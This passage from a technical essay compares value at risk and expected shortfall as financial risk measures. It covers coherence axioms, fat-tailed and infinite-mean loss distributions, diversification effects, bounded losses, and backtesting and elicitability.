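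$$\text{minimize } \; c + \frac{1}{n(1-p)}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \quad \text{subject to } \; u_i \ge L_i - c, \;\; u_i \ge 0.$$

At the optimum, each uᵢ equals the amount by which the loss exceeds the reserve, or zero if it doesn't. The problem is linear, so standard software can solve it with thousands of scenarios. It is also convex, so a portfolio that no small change can improve is the best overall.

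VaR does not have this property. To minimize VaR at 99% over 1,000 scenarios, the investor has to decide which ten scenarios may exceed the cut-off, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario based value at risk* explains that this requires integer programming, which becomes harder as the number of scenarios grows, and that investors can use ES as a substitute. Since ES is never below VaR at the same level, a portfolio with a low ES must also have a low VaR, though not necessarily the lowest possible.

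### Selling insurance beyond the cut-off

Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event that has a 0.9% chance of happening this year. The trader collects a premium of $2m and must pay $100m if the event happens. The position has a 99.1% chance of making $2m, so its VaR at 99% is −$2m. By this measure, it is less risky than holding nothing. If the trader sells ten times as much, VaR falls to −$20m, while the possible loss grows to $980m.

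The worst 1% of outcomes consists of the event, with a net loss of $98m, and another 0.1% in which the trader keeps the premium. So

$$\text{ES}_{0.99} = \frac{0.009 \times \$98\text{m} - 0.001 \times \$2\text{m}}{0.01} = \$88\text{m}.$$

VaR does rise a little when the trader adds the insurance to other positions. Suppose the desk's losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a VaR of $10m, and the insured event is independent of them. The event accounts for most of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the cut-off moves further into the tail of the desk's ordinary losses. VaR rises to about $11.3m, and a larger payout would not raise it further, while ES rises from about $11.5m to $89m.

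Raising the confidence level of VaR to 99.5% only moves the cut-off, as median shortfall does. The trader can switch to an event with a probability of 0.4%, which falls beyond the new cut-off. ES has no such cut-off, although it gives less weight to rarer events. For example, a $100m payout with a probability of 0.01% adds about $1m to ES at 99%.

This assumes that the bank's model includes the event and gets its probability roughly right. If the bank uses historical simulation and the event is not in its historical data, ES is −$2m, the same as VaR. ES makes it harder to hide a known risk beyond the cut-off, but it can't help a supervisor find a risk that is missing from the model.

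### Mergers and illiquid positions

Subadditivity itself has critics. Embrechts and Wang mention Dhaene and colleagues, who asked in 2008 whether a coherent measure can be too subadditive. To see why this might be a concern, suppose two banks each hold one of the two bonds and capital equal to its ES, 80. If one bond defaults, its owner is short by 20. If the banks merge and reduce their capital to the joint ES of 103.2, they can cover one default in full. But if both bonds default, the merged bank is short by 96.8, while the separate banks would have been short by a total of 40.

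The average shortfall still drops, from 1.6 to about 0.15, because single defaults are much more common than double ones. For most purposes this is a good trade-off. A supervisor mainly concerned about the rare year in which everything fails at once might reasonably want the merged bank to hold more, and could ask for a higher confidence level.

Some critics also point out that keeping companies separate protects each from the other's losses. If a risky subsidiary fails, its parent loses only what it has invested, whereas a merger exposes the whole group. This is true, but a merger changes who bears the losses and leaves the total loss on the assets the same. A regulator who cares about contagion between companies has to consider more than that total.

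Positive homogeneity is harder to defend for large positions in illiquid markets. Suppose a share falls by 20% in a crisis, and selling it quickly costs a further 1% of the position's value for every $10m sold. An investor with $10m of shares loses $2m from the fall and $0.1m from the sale. An investor with $100m loses $20m from the fall and $10m from the sale, so a position ten times as large loses about 14 times as much. Subadditivity has the same problem, because it implies that two identical positions together never need more than twice the capital of one.

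In 2002 Föllmer and Schied, and in the same year Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, proposed a broader class of measures that avoids this. A convex risk measure replaces homogeneity and subadditivity with a single condition on mixtures. If a mixture M consists of a fraction w of the first portfolio and a fraction 1−w of the second, then

$$\rho(M) \le w\,\rho(L_1) + (1-w)\,\rho(L_2).$$

Mixing two portfolios still cannot give a higher risk than the weighted average of the two. But if holding nothing has zero risk, the condition allows the risk of a position to grow faster than its size. An example is the entropic risk measure,

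$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln E\left[e^{\theta L}\right],$$

where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 0.01, one bond from the earlier example has a risk of 6.6 and a double holding has a risk of 22.8, about 3.4 times as much. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, survey the theory that has grown out of axioms like these.

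But the entropic measure is infinite for any loss with a power-law tail, however large the tail index, so it would be unusable for many of the losses that ES can handle. A simpler solution is to keep ES and include the cost of selling in the loss distribution. In the share example, the analyst would enter a crisis loss of $30m for the large holding, not ten times $2.1m, and then calculate ES as usual. This requires an estimate of how far a forced sale would move the price, but a convex measure would need the same estimate for the capital to match the actual cost.

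### Should the worst losses count more?

ES gives every part of the tail the same weight. Compare two portfolios that lose nothing in 99% of cases. In the worst 1%, the first always loses $100m, while the second is equally likely to lose $10m or $190m. Both have an ES of $100m at 99%. A bank with capital of $150m would survive any loss on the first but might fail because of the second.

Spectral risk measures, the subject of *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, let the user give more weight to worse outcomes. They have the form

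$$\rho(L) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\text{VaR}_u(L)\,du,$$

where the weights w(u) are never negative, add up to 1 and never fall as u rises. For ES the weight is zero below p and constant above it. VaR puts all its weight at p and none beyond, so its weights do fall, and this is why it doesn't belong to the family.

Each spectral measure is a weighted average of ES at different levels, so it is also subadditive, as Embrechts and Wang note. A simple example is the average of ES at 99% and ES at 99.5%, which weights the worst half of the 1% tail three times as heavily as the other half. This average is $100m for the first portfolio and $145m for the second.

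The weights are difficult to choose. Investors can match them to their own aversion to risk, but a regulator would have to defend one set of weights for every bank. Greater weight on the extreme tail also makes the result depend more on the outcomes with the least data. ES avoids most of this choice, but it treats a loss of $190m as 19 times as bad as a loss of $10m.

Users can get some of the same information by looking at ES at several levels. If one portfolio has a lower ES than another at every level, every risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility will like it at least as much as the other. The converse is also true. This is a strong argument for the ES family as a whole, but it doesn't justify relying on one level, and portfolios often rank differently at different levels.

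### An axiomatic argument for ES alone

The coherence axioms don't single out ES. The ordinary expected loss satisfies all four, and so does the largest possible loss. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, looked for axioms that only ES satisfies. They kept monotonicity and added three others:

- Law invariance: two losses with the same distribution have the same risk.
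- Prudence: if a series of approximations converges to the true loss, the risk calculated from them does not converge to something below the true risk.
- No reward for concentration: there is some stress event such that, if two portfolios both suffer their largest losses in that event, their combined risk equals the sum of their separate risks.

They proved that any measure with these properties must be ES at some level p, once it is scaled so that a guaranteed loss of $1 has a risk of $1. The probability of the stress event is 1−p. They did not assume subadditivity, but it follows because ES is subadditive.

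VaR satisfies every axiom except the one on concentration. Suppose a stress event has a probability of 1%, and two portfolios each lose $10m when it happens. Otherwise, the first loses a random amount between zero and $10m and the second loses the remainder, so together they lose exactly $10m. The 99% VaR is $10m for each portfolio and also $10m for the two combined, half the sum of the separate figures, even though they lose $20m together in the stress event. So VaR can reward concentration as well as penalize diversification, as it did in the example with two bonds. ES is $10m for each portfolio and $20m for the two combined.

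Real portfolios can behave somewhat like this. Wang and Zitikis found that the six worst of the 252 trading days in 2009 were the same for the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones index, so ES over the worst 2.4% of days gives no diversification benefit for holding all three. They chose the year as an illustration and report that the pattern appeared only sometimes and approximately in other periods they tried.

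The theorem also requires losses with a finite average. On any of the wider classes of losses that Wang and Zitikis considered, the only measure that satisfies the axioms assigns zero risk to every loss. They don't see this as a problem for portfolio losses, which is reasonable for shares and bonds but not for the most extreme catastrophe insurance.

The strength of the argument depends mostly on the axiom about concentration, as Wang and Zitikis acknowledge. This axiom rules out any credit for losses that offset each other within a crisis. Suppose that in the worst 1% of cases one portfolio loses $190m whenever another loses $10m, and the reverse is equally likely. Together they always lose $200m in these cases, so each protects the owner against the other's worst outcome. Their ES figures add up to $200m, the same as their joint ES. The spectral measure from the previous example gives $145m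 for each portfolio and $200m for both together, which is $90m less than the sum of the two. A regulator could reasonably think that this hedge deserves some credit, even though both portfolios lose money in the same crisis.

*Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls the axiom "arguably quite strong", although Ruodu Wang co-wrote both papers. It replaces the axiom with concentration aversion, which does not require the risks of concentrated portfolios to add up exactly. Every measure with this property is a function of ES and the expected loss, and adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a continuity condition again leaves only ES. The spectral measure in the hedging example satisfies those other conditions, so it must violate concentration aversion. A regulator who wants to give credit for hedges that work inside a crisis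 would therefore have to reject the weaker axiom too.

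## The case against relying on either measure

The axioms that support ES are criteria for summarizing a loss distribution, and they take the distribution as given. In 2012, while banking regulators were considering a switch from VaR to ES, the risk consultant David Rowe argued that ES encourages false confidence in distributional analysis. Because ES reflects the size of the losses beyond VaR, a manager may conclude that the tail has been measured, even though the figure comes from the same model and data as VaR.

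This is a claim about how people read risk reports, not an argument for VaR, which has a history of giving false comfort too. A bank could answer Rowe by printing a margin of error next to its ES, but that helps only if the margin is small enough to be useful. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, found that risk forecasts are extremely uncertain in small samples, and that VaR is more accurate than ES. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) reports the same ranking for heavy-tailed losses at high confidence levels. It also warns that a simple standard error for ES is too small, because it treats the VaR cut-off as known when the cut-off is also an estimate.

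### Why fat tails have no typical disaster

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability of a loss above x is

$$P(L > x) = x^{-\alpha}, \quad x \ge 1.$$

Setting this probability equal to 1−p and solving for x gives VaR. Averaging VaR over every level from p to 100% gives ES:

$$\text{VaR}_p = (1-p)^{-1/\alpha}, \qquad \text{ES}_p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\text{VaR}_p \quad (\alpha > 1).$$

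When α is 1 or less, the integral for ES grows without limit.

| Tail index α | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 64.6 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 65.8 | 724 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite | – |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | infinite | – |

(The ratio of 2.11 that Embrechts and colleagues give for α equal to 2 belongs to a version of the distribution that starts at zero.)

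The ratio in the last column doesn't depend on the confidence level. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) builds its argument on this property. For a normal distribution, the average loss beyond four standard deviations is only about 4.2 standard deviations, so knowing that a loss has crossed that threshold gives a fairly good idea of its size. For a Pareto tail with α equal to 1.5, losses above $1bn average $3bn, and losses above $100bn average $300bn. Even a very high threshold is therefore little guide to the size of the losses beyond it. In Taleb's terms, such a distribution has no characteristic scale, so there is no "typical" collapse or disaster.

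Taleb gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 set out to hedge against a collapse in the property market. He says the bank took positions that would gain from a mild decline but lose from a severe one. It correctly expected a crisis but lost $10bn on the hedge.

A supporter of ES could accept Taleb's point that there is no typical disaster, because it counts against VaR more than against ES as a concept. His complaint is about people who multiply the probability of crossing a threshold by the loss at the threshold, and ignore how far beyond it the loss may go. For a Pareto loss with α equal to 1.1, that understates the expected loss from the tail by a factor of 11. ES doesn't make this mistake, so Taleb's objection to ES has to be that nobody can estimate it.

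### Averages that settle slowly or never

Taleb calculates how many observations a sample mean needs to be as stable as the mean of 30 normal observations. For one-sided losses, it needs 79 when the tail exponent α is 1.75, 737 when α is 1.5, about 1.9 million (some 7,500 years of trading days) when α is 1.25, and about 186 trillion when α is 1.125. These figures are for the mean of the whole distribution. ES at 99% uses only one observation in a hundred, so it needs a record roughly a hundred times as long.

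Taleb himself recommends estimating the tail exponent α from the large losses and putting it into the formula for the tail average, which is better than computing the average from the sample. He calls this a plug-in estimate and the result a shadow mean. It accounts for losses bigger than any on record because the fitted power law extends past them. This weakens any claim that fat tails make ES impossible to estimate.

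The plug-in works less well when α is low. With 100 losses from a Pareto distribution, the standard error of the estimated α is about a tenth of its value. If the estimate is 3, a plausible figure for market returns, α is probably between 2.4 and 3.6 and ES at 99% between about 5 and 12, which is a wide range but one a bank could work with. If the estimate is 1.2, α is probably between 0.96 and 1.44, which puts VaR at 99% between about 25 and 120 and ES between about 80 and infinity.

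Uncertainty about α also raises the estimate of ES. Suppose an analyst thinks α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3. The ratio of ES to VaR is 11 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, an average of 7.7, whereas the ratio at the midpoint of 1.2 is 6. If the analyst gives any weight to values of 1 or below, the average is infinite.

*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) formalizes this problem. It considers all Pareto models with a finite mean, penalizes those that fit the data badly, and calculates the worst resulting ES. Unless the analyst truncates the losses or the models, this ES is infinite for any number of observations. The paper also derives a best-case rule that N observations can't in general support an estimate of ES for tail probabilities below c/N, where c is a constant. If c were 10, for example, 1,000 observations might support an ES at 99% but not one at 99.9%.

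When α is 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite, so more data do not make its estimate converge. Any sample still gives a finite result, because the estimate averages the worst 1% of a finite number of losses.

If α is 1, VaR at 99% is 100 and ES is infinite. The kth largest of n losses is then roughly n/k, so the ten worst losses in a sample of 1,000 run from about 1,000 down to 100, and their average, the estimated ES, is about 290. The estimate rises to about 750 with 100,000 losses and about 1,200 with ten million. An analyst with only one of these samples would see nothing odd about it. Doubling the sample would raise the estimate only modestly, and the analyst might put that down to chance. If α is 1.1, the true ES is finite, at 724, but the corresponding rule gives an estimate of only about 170 from 1,000 losses.

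Both measures usually underestimate tail losses because the losses that matter most are the ones a sample is least likely to contain. Taleb compares this to building a levee to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood was worse than any before it, so a levee built by the same rule would have failed. Historical simulation has the same flaw, whether the bank uses value at risk or expected shortfall.

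A single enormous loss can rule out a thin tail, but a fat tail remains possible even after years without such a loss. Taleb's example is Argentina's stock market, where the fall on 12 August 2019 showed that the tail was much fatter than earlier data had suggested. A risk manager who has seen only calm markets therefore knows less about the tail than the length of the record implies.

### When diversification raises VaR

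VaR penalizes diversification when losses have an infinite mean, which weakens its appeal as a fallback even though it remains finite. The case for VaR showed this penalty approximately, and only far in the tail. In one example, the penalty holds exactly at every confidence level.

The Lévy distribution is a fat-tailed distribution with α equal to 1/2. It describes how long a continuous random walk with no drift takes to reach a point a given distance away. To reach a point two steps away, the walk must first cover one step and then another, so the total time is the sum of two independent waiting times for one step. But the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance, so the time for two steps has the same distribution as four times the time for one. Therefore, if L₁ and L₂ are independent losses with this distribution,

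$$L_1 + L_2 \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; 4L_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{VaR}_p(L_1+L_2) = 4\,\text{VaR}_p(L_1).$$

If VaR were subadditive, the VaR of two such losses together would be at most twice the VaR of one. In standard units, one loss has a 99% VaR of about 6,400, so the limit for two would be about 12,700, but their combined VaR is about 25,500. An investor who holds half of each loss therefore has twice the VaR of one who holds all of a single loss. The sum of n losses has the same distribution as n² times one loss, so their average has the same distribution as n times one loss. Averaging a thousand losses therefore multiplies the VaR by a thousand instead of making the result more stable.

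Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove a general theorem of this kind. (Paul Embrechts is the mathematician who defended VaR against ES.) For losses that meet its conditions, and weights θ that are positive and add up to 1,

$$P(\theta_1 L_1 + \dots + \theta_n L_n > x) > P(L_1 > x)$$

at every threshold x that a single loss might or might not exceed. The VaR of the mixture is therefore higher than the VaR of a single loss at every level p.

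The theorem has three conditions. First, the losses must all have the same distribution. Second, that distribution must be "super-Pareto", which means that applying an increasing convex function to a Pareto loss with α equal to 1 can produce it. Every Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less qualifies, as do several other infinite-mean families. Third, the losses must be independent or "weakly negatively associated". Under weak negative association, knowing that one loss is small never makes the others more likely to be small.

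Two independent losses are enough to show how spreading an investment can make a large loss more likely. With α equal to 1, a single loss exceeds 10 with probability 10%. If an investor instead holds half of each of two such losses, the average reaches 10 whenever either loss reaches 19, because the other is at least 1. The probability that at least one of them does so is 2/19 − 1/361, or 10.25%, already more than 10%. The average can also reach 10 in other ways, for example if both losses are 12, which brings the exact probability to about 11.5%. The same comparison works at every threshold above 1. Spreading the investment reduces the effect of each loss but exposes the investor to more of them, and with tails this fat the added exposure outweighs the reduction.

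This can't happen when the mean is finite. A weighted average of identically distributed losses has the same mean as each loss, so it can't be more likely than a single loss to exceed every threshold. Chen and colleagues show that a finite mean rules out the result under any form of dependence, except where the losses are all identical.

The penalty varies a good deal with α. When α is 1, splitting an investment between two losses raises VaR at 99% only from 100 to about 103. Far in the tail, splitting multiplies VaR by 2^(1/α − 1), which is about 1.35 when α is 0.7 and 1.6 when α is 0.6.

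*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) studies a market in which each participant starts with one infinite-mean Pareto loss. In equilibrium, the participants may swap whole losses but will not share them. They may still benefit from passing losses to outsiders with a greater tolerance for risk. If the model is right, the outlook for pooling catastrophe risks among reinsurers is poor.

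The theorem doesn't show that every sensible person should avoid diversification, because a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would assign an expected utility of minus infinity to both the single loss and the mixture, and so couldn't rank them. The theorem also doesn't cover most forms of positive dependence. The 2024 paper extends it to losses that move perfectly together, and to mixtures of that case with independence, but finds no other natural model of positive dependence for which it holds. Losses in a financial crisis are usually positively dependent, though few people would expect that to make diversification more attractive.

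### Which losses seem to have an infinite mean

Infinite means are easy to produce. If U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, so its mean is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024) give this example in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* and review published estimates for real losses.

| Type of loss | Reported tail index α |
|---|---|
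| Bank operational losses (eight business lines) | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Some windstorms | about 0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Operational losses are a bank's losses from failures of its people, processes or systems, such as fraud. The estimates come from Moscadelli's 2004 study of more than 40,000 losses collected by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Six of the eight business lines had an estimated α below 1, but only two of the six were significantly below 1 at the 95% confidence level. For the other four, the data are compatible with a finite mean.

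Unlike the other ranges in the table, the earthquake range comes from standard seismic theory, and it includes values above and below 1. Insurers' working assumptions are somewhat milder than most of the values in the table. The default values in a Swiss solvency document run from 1 to 2 for most major types of damage insurance, with only some aircraft cover at 1.

Much of this evidence depends on the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest losses in a sample. With the losses in order of size, so that X₁ is the largest,

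$$\hat\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln X_j - \ln X_k\right)^{-1}.$$

The estimator uses how far the k largest losses spread above the smallest of them on a logarithmic scale, and a wider spread gives a lower estimate. If the five largest losses are 1,000, 500, 333, 250 and 200, the estimate is 1.53. If the largest had been 2,000, the estimate would be 1.26. Some analysts divide by k−1 instead of k, which gives 1.23 and 1.01. These differences become small with hundreds of losses, but the analyst still has to choose k. The usual method is to plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a flat stretch. Sometimes there is no flat stretch, as Chen and Wang note of data on AT&T shares. Losses that depend on each other over time can also distort the result.

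Analysts typically estimate the tail index from the largest 1% to 5% of losses in the sample. An estimate of 0.9 based on 100 large losses has a 95% range of roughly 0.72 to 1.08, so the analyst can't rule out a finite mean, which requires an index above 1. To rule it out, the analyst would need over 300 large losses, and therefore a record of roughly 6,000 to 31,000 losses in all, which few catastrophes have.

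A popular check also fails when the mean loss is infinite, which is when it would be most useful. Analysts plot the average excess over a threshold against the threshold to see whether losses fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model of losses above a high threshold. Under this model, the average excess rises linearly with the threshold, but if the mean is infinite, there is no true average excess to plot.

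Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean model generated a real dataset, and claim only that such models fit their examples better overall than finite-mean ones. That seems a fair reading for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, where the whole reported range of α is well below 1. For operational losses it is closer to an open question. But even without proof that the mean is infinite, an analyst who can't tell from the data whether α is 0.9 or 1.1 can't tell whether ES is infinite or 11 times VaR.

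### The reply that losses are bounded

Every real loss has an upper bound, since a bank cannot lose more money than exists and a war cannot kill more people than are alive. The mean and ES of any real loss are therefore finite. Chen and Wang accept that losses are bounded, but they argue that models with an infinite mean often describe the available data better, and that imposing a bound may give results that vary widely with the method used.

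The easiest way to impose a bound is to cut the distribution off. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α equal to 1/2, and the analyst knows that no loss can exceed 1,000. The mean is 32 if the analyst discards the part of the distribution above 1,000 and scales up the rest, but 62 if the analyst counts every larger loss as exactly 1,000.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smoother method for losses with an extremely high but finite bound. Let Y be the loss, m its minimum and H the bound. They transform each loss into

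$$Z = m - H\ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-m}\right).$$

The transformation barely changes losses far below the bound. With m equal to 1 and H equal to 1,000, a loss of 10 becomes 10.05, a loss of 500 becomes 693, and a loss of 999 becomes about 6,900. As Y approaches 1,000, Z goes to infinity, so the transformed losses have no upper bound. The analyst can then fit a power law to their tail with the standard tools of extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large observations. The fitted α may well be below 1. The analyst then reverses the transformation, which brings every value back below H, and calculates the mean of the original losses. This mean is finite and includes losses larger than any in the record.

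Unlike a simple cut-off, the method avoids a sudden break in the distribution at the bound, where extreme value theory would stop working. If the transformed losses in the example are Pareto with α equal to 1/2, the method gives a mean of about 55.

The result still depends on the bound. If H rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the mean rises from 55 to about 560. This may be acceptable for war deaths, where the world's population is an obvious limit. For many financial losses, the analyst knows a limit exists but cannot place it even to within a factor of 100. ES has the same weakness. With the same Pareto distribution, and with every loss above the bound counted as equal to it, ES at 99% is about 190,000 for a bound of one million and about 6.3 million for a bound of one billion. VaR is 10,000 in both cases. The bound makes ES finite, but most of the figure then comes from an assumption about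 losses nobody has seen.

Diversification can still be unsafe when losses are bounded. Chen and colleagues prove that a similar preference for holding a single loss remains when the losses are truncated, as long as the bounds are high enough.

Suppose an investor holds half of each of two losses. A loss of 40,000 on either one is enough to push the total above 20,000, and any excess over 40,000 makes no difference to the probability of this happening. A bound anywhere above 40,000 therefore leaves that probability unchanged. With α equal to 1/2, VaR at 99% is 10,000 for one loss and almost exactly 20,000 for half of each of two, even if no loss can exceed one million.

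ES ranks the two choices the other way. With a bound of one million, splitting the investment lowers ES at 99% from about 190,000 to about 180,000, a fall of about 5%, while VaR doubles. An investor who has 15,000 in capital and cares only about staying solvent should hold one loss, while an investor who has to pay the whole loss does slightly better by splitting. Both measures are correct for what they measure, but a risk manager who used only one would get a firm recommendation that depends almost entirely on the choice of measure.

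The reply is stronger when there are many losses. If the same investor spreads the money over 10,000 independent losses, each no larger than one million, the average settles close to its mean of about 2,000, and VaR at 99% falls to just under 3,000, so pooling reduces risk again. The penalty therefore persists only if the bound is high relative to the number of losses in the pool. A cyber insurer with thousands of separate small clients may have enough losses to avoid the penalty, provided that one piece of malicious software can't hit them all. A reinsurer covering a dozen possible catastrophes probably doesn't have enough.

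### Limiting exposure instead of measuring it

Taleb therefore recommends changing the exposure instead of trying to forecast the tail. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, a 2011 submission to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he wrote that extreme financial risks cannot be measured "in any possible quantitative and predictive manner". He wanted the financial system to be robust and opposed plans for centralized risk management. In the later book he advises against writing any insurance contract without a payout limit if a catastrophe is possible. An insurer that caps each policy at $10m knows the most that one policy can cost without estimating α.

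Some readers have complained that Taleb attacks the standard tools without offering a substitute. He replies that a pilot is better off knowing an instrument is broken than trusting a false reading.

This is good advice where a contract can set the limit, but it transfers the remaining risk to someone else. If a storm causes $50m of damage to a client with a $10m policy, the client bears the other $40m, so the limit doesn't help a government concerned with total losses. Someone also has to decide how high the limit should be and how much capital an insurer with 1,000 such policies should hold. Those decisions depend on how likely the policies are to pay out together, which again requires estimating the tail of a distribution, though this tail is bounded and easier to estimate from data.

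## Whether a tail estimate can be tested against outcomes

Banks and supervisors test tail estimates with a backtest, which compares past risk forecasts with the losses that followed. VaR has had a simple backtest since the 1990s. Whether ES can have one became a matter of technical dispute after 2011.

### Counting exceedances

An exceedance is a day on which the loss is larger than the VaR forecast for that day. If the forecasts are right and losses are continuous, each day has probability 1−p of an exceedance, whatever the bank holds and whatever the shape of its loss distribution. If exceedances are also independent from day to day, their number N over T days follows the binomial distribution:

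$$P(N = k) = \binom{T}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{\,T-k}.$$

A supervisor therefore needs only a yes or no for each day and never has to look inside the bank's model.

The Basel Committee's version of the test dates from 1996. It uses 250 trading days and one-day VaR at 99%, so a correct model produces 2.5 exceedances on average. Up to four exceedances put the model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the capital requirement rises with the count. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes the model is faulty.

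| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Correct model (1% a day) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The test is weak because a model that produces exceedances at twice the intended rate still stays in the green zone 44% of the time. If losses are normal, such a model understates VaR by about 12%. A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models, but the current one already puts about one in nine good models outside the green zone.

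A wrong model is easier to detect with a longer record and a lower confidence level. Suppose a supervisor sets the cut-off so that a correct model fails at most about 5% of the time. The last column below gives the chance of catching a model whose true exceedance rate is double the stated rate.

| VaR level | Days | Expected exceedances | Model fails at | Chance of catching the bad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
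| 97.5% | 250 | 6.25 | 11 | 71% |
| 97.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 34 | 99% |
| 99% | 250 | 2.5 | 6 | 38% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 250 | 0.25 | 2 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 14% |

A year of daily data is almost no use for testing a 99.9% value at risk estimate. A correct model has a 78% chance of producing no exceedances in that year, and a model with twice the correct exceedance rate has a 61% chance.

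Counting exceedances also leaves out their size and timing. If VaR is $10m, a loss of $11m and a loss of $1bn each add one to the count. A bank with three exceedances in one week gets the same result as a bank with three exceedances months apart, although the cluster suggests that the first bank's model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile.

### Scoring forecasts

A different way to judge forecasts is to give each one a penalty that depends on how far it was from the outcome. For a VaR forecast x and an actual loss y, the usual penalty is

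$$S(x,y) = (\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\} - p)(x-y),$$

where the indicator is 1 if the forecast was at least as large as the loss and 0 otherwise. At the 99% level, a forecast that is too low costs 99 cents for each dollar of error, and one that is too high costs 1 cent. Raising the forecast by a dollar therefore pays off as long as the chance of a larger loss is above 1%. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the 99% quantile, which is VaR.

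A statistic is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the statistic's true value. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median.

Scores can distinguish between models that have the same number of exceedances. Suppose a desk loses nothing on 197 days and $20m on each of three others. One model forecasts a 99% VaR of $10m every day, and another forecasts $14m. Both have three exceedances, but the total penalty is $49.4m for the first model and $45.4m for the second, so the second did better.

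### Why no scoring rule works for ES alone

Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009, published in a statistics journal in 2011) that expected shortfall is not elicitable. Weber had shown this in 2006, but few people in finance had heard of elicitability before Gneiting's article.

A small example at p = 50%, where ES is the average of the worst half of outcomes, is enough to show why. Loss A is always 1, so its ES is 1. Loss B is 2 with probability 25% and otherwise 0. The worst half of its outcomes is split evenly between 2 and 0, so its ES is also 1. Now toss a fair coin to decide which of the two losses occurs. The result is 2 with probability 12.5%, 1 with probability 50% and 0 with probability 37.5%, so

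$$\text{ES}_{0.5} = \frac{0.125 \times 2 + 0.375 \times 1}{0.5} = 1.25.$$

Suppose a scoring rule for ES existed. A forecast of 1 would have the lowest expected penalty under both A and B. The expected penalty under the coin toss is the average of those two penalties, so a forecast of 1 would also have the lowest expected penalty under the coin toss. But the true ES of the coin toss is 1.25, so the rule would reward a wrong forecast. If an elicitable statistic has the same value for two distributions, it must have that value for every mixture of them, and ES does not meet this condition.

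*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* concludes that nobody can tell which of the competing forecasts of such a statistic is best by comparing their errors, whatever scoring function they use. Some people went further, including Gary Dunn, head of risk analytics for Europe at Morgan Stanley, who told an industry conference in 2013 that the problem made it impossible to backtest ES at all.

Some researchers proposed replacing ES with expectiles, which are both coherent and elicitable. An expectile is the level x at which the expected excess of losses over x is a fixed fraction of the expected amount by which they fall below x. Expectiles have serious drawbacks, however. The definition uses gains as well as losses, so two banks with the same possible losses but different possible profits can have different capital requirements. An expectile can also treat a share as a partial hedge for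 a call option on that share, even though both lose money when the share price falls.

### Three direct tests of ES

Carlo Acerbi, who had helped to define ES, and his colleague Székely at the financial data firm MSCI answered the critics in *Back-testing expected shortfall* (2014). They argue that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for validating one. A supervisor has to decide whether a particular bank's model is acceptable, and each bank has its own portfolio, so there is no common series of losses on which to rank the banks. They also point out that the standard VaR backtest does not rely on VaR being elicitable. It works because an exceedance is a yes-or-no event with a known probability.

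They offer three tests. With losses as positive numbers and N exceedances of VaR in T days, two of them are

$$Z_{\text{size}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{exceedances}} \frac{L_t}{\text{ES}_t}, \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T(1-p)}\sum_{\text{exceedances}} \frac{L_t}{\text{ES}_t}.$$

The statistics for the size test and the joint test both have an expected value of zero if the model is right, and a negative result is a sign of understated risk. The size test divides by the actual number of exceedances, so it checks only how large they were and needs a separate test of VaR. The joint test divides by the expected number, so it responds to both frequency and size.

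Suppose a bank forecasts an ES of $10m at 97.5% every day for 250 days. If its model is correct, it should expect 6.25 exceedances averaging $10m. If it has nine averaging $12m, the size statistic is −0.2 and the joint statistic is 1 − 108/62.5 = −0.73. Acerbi and Székely found that a correct model gives a joint statistic below about −0.7 5% of the time, almost regardless of the shape of the tail, so this bank narrowly fails. Six exceedances averaging $18m would give the same joint statistic.

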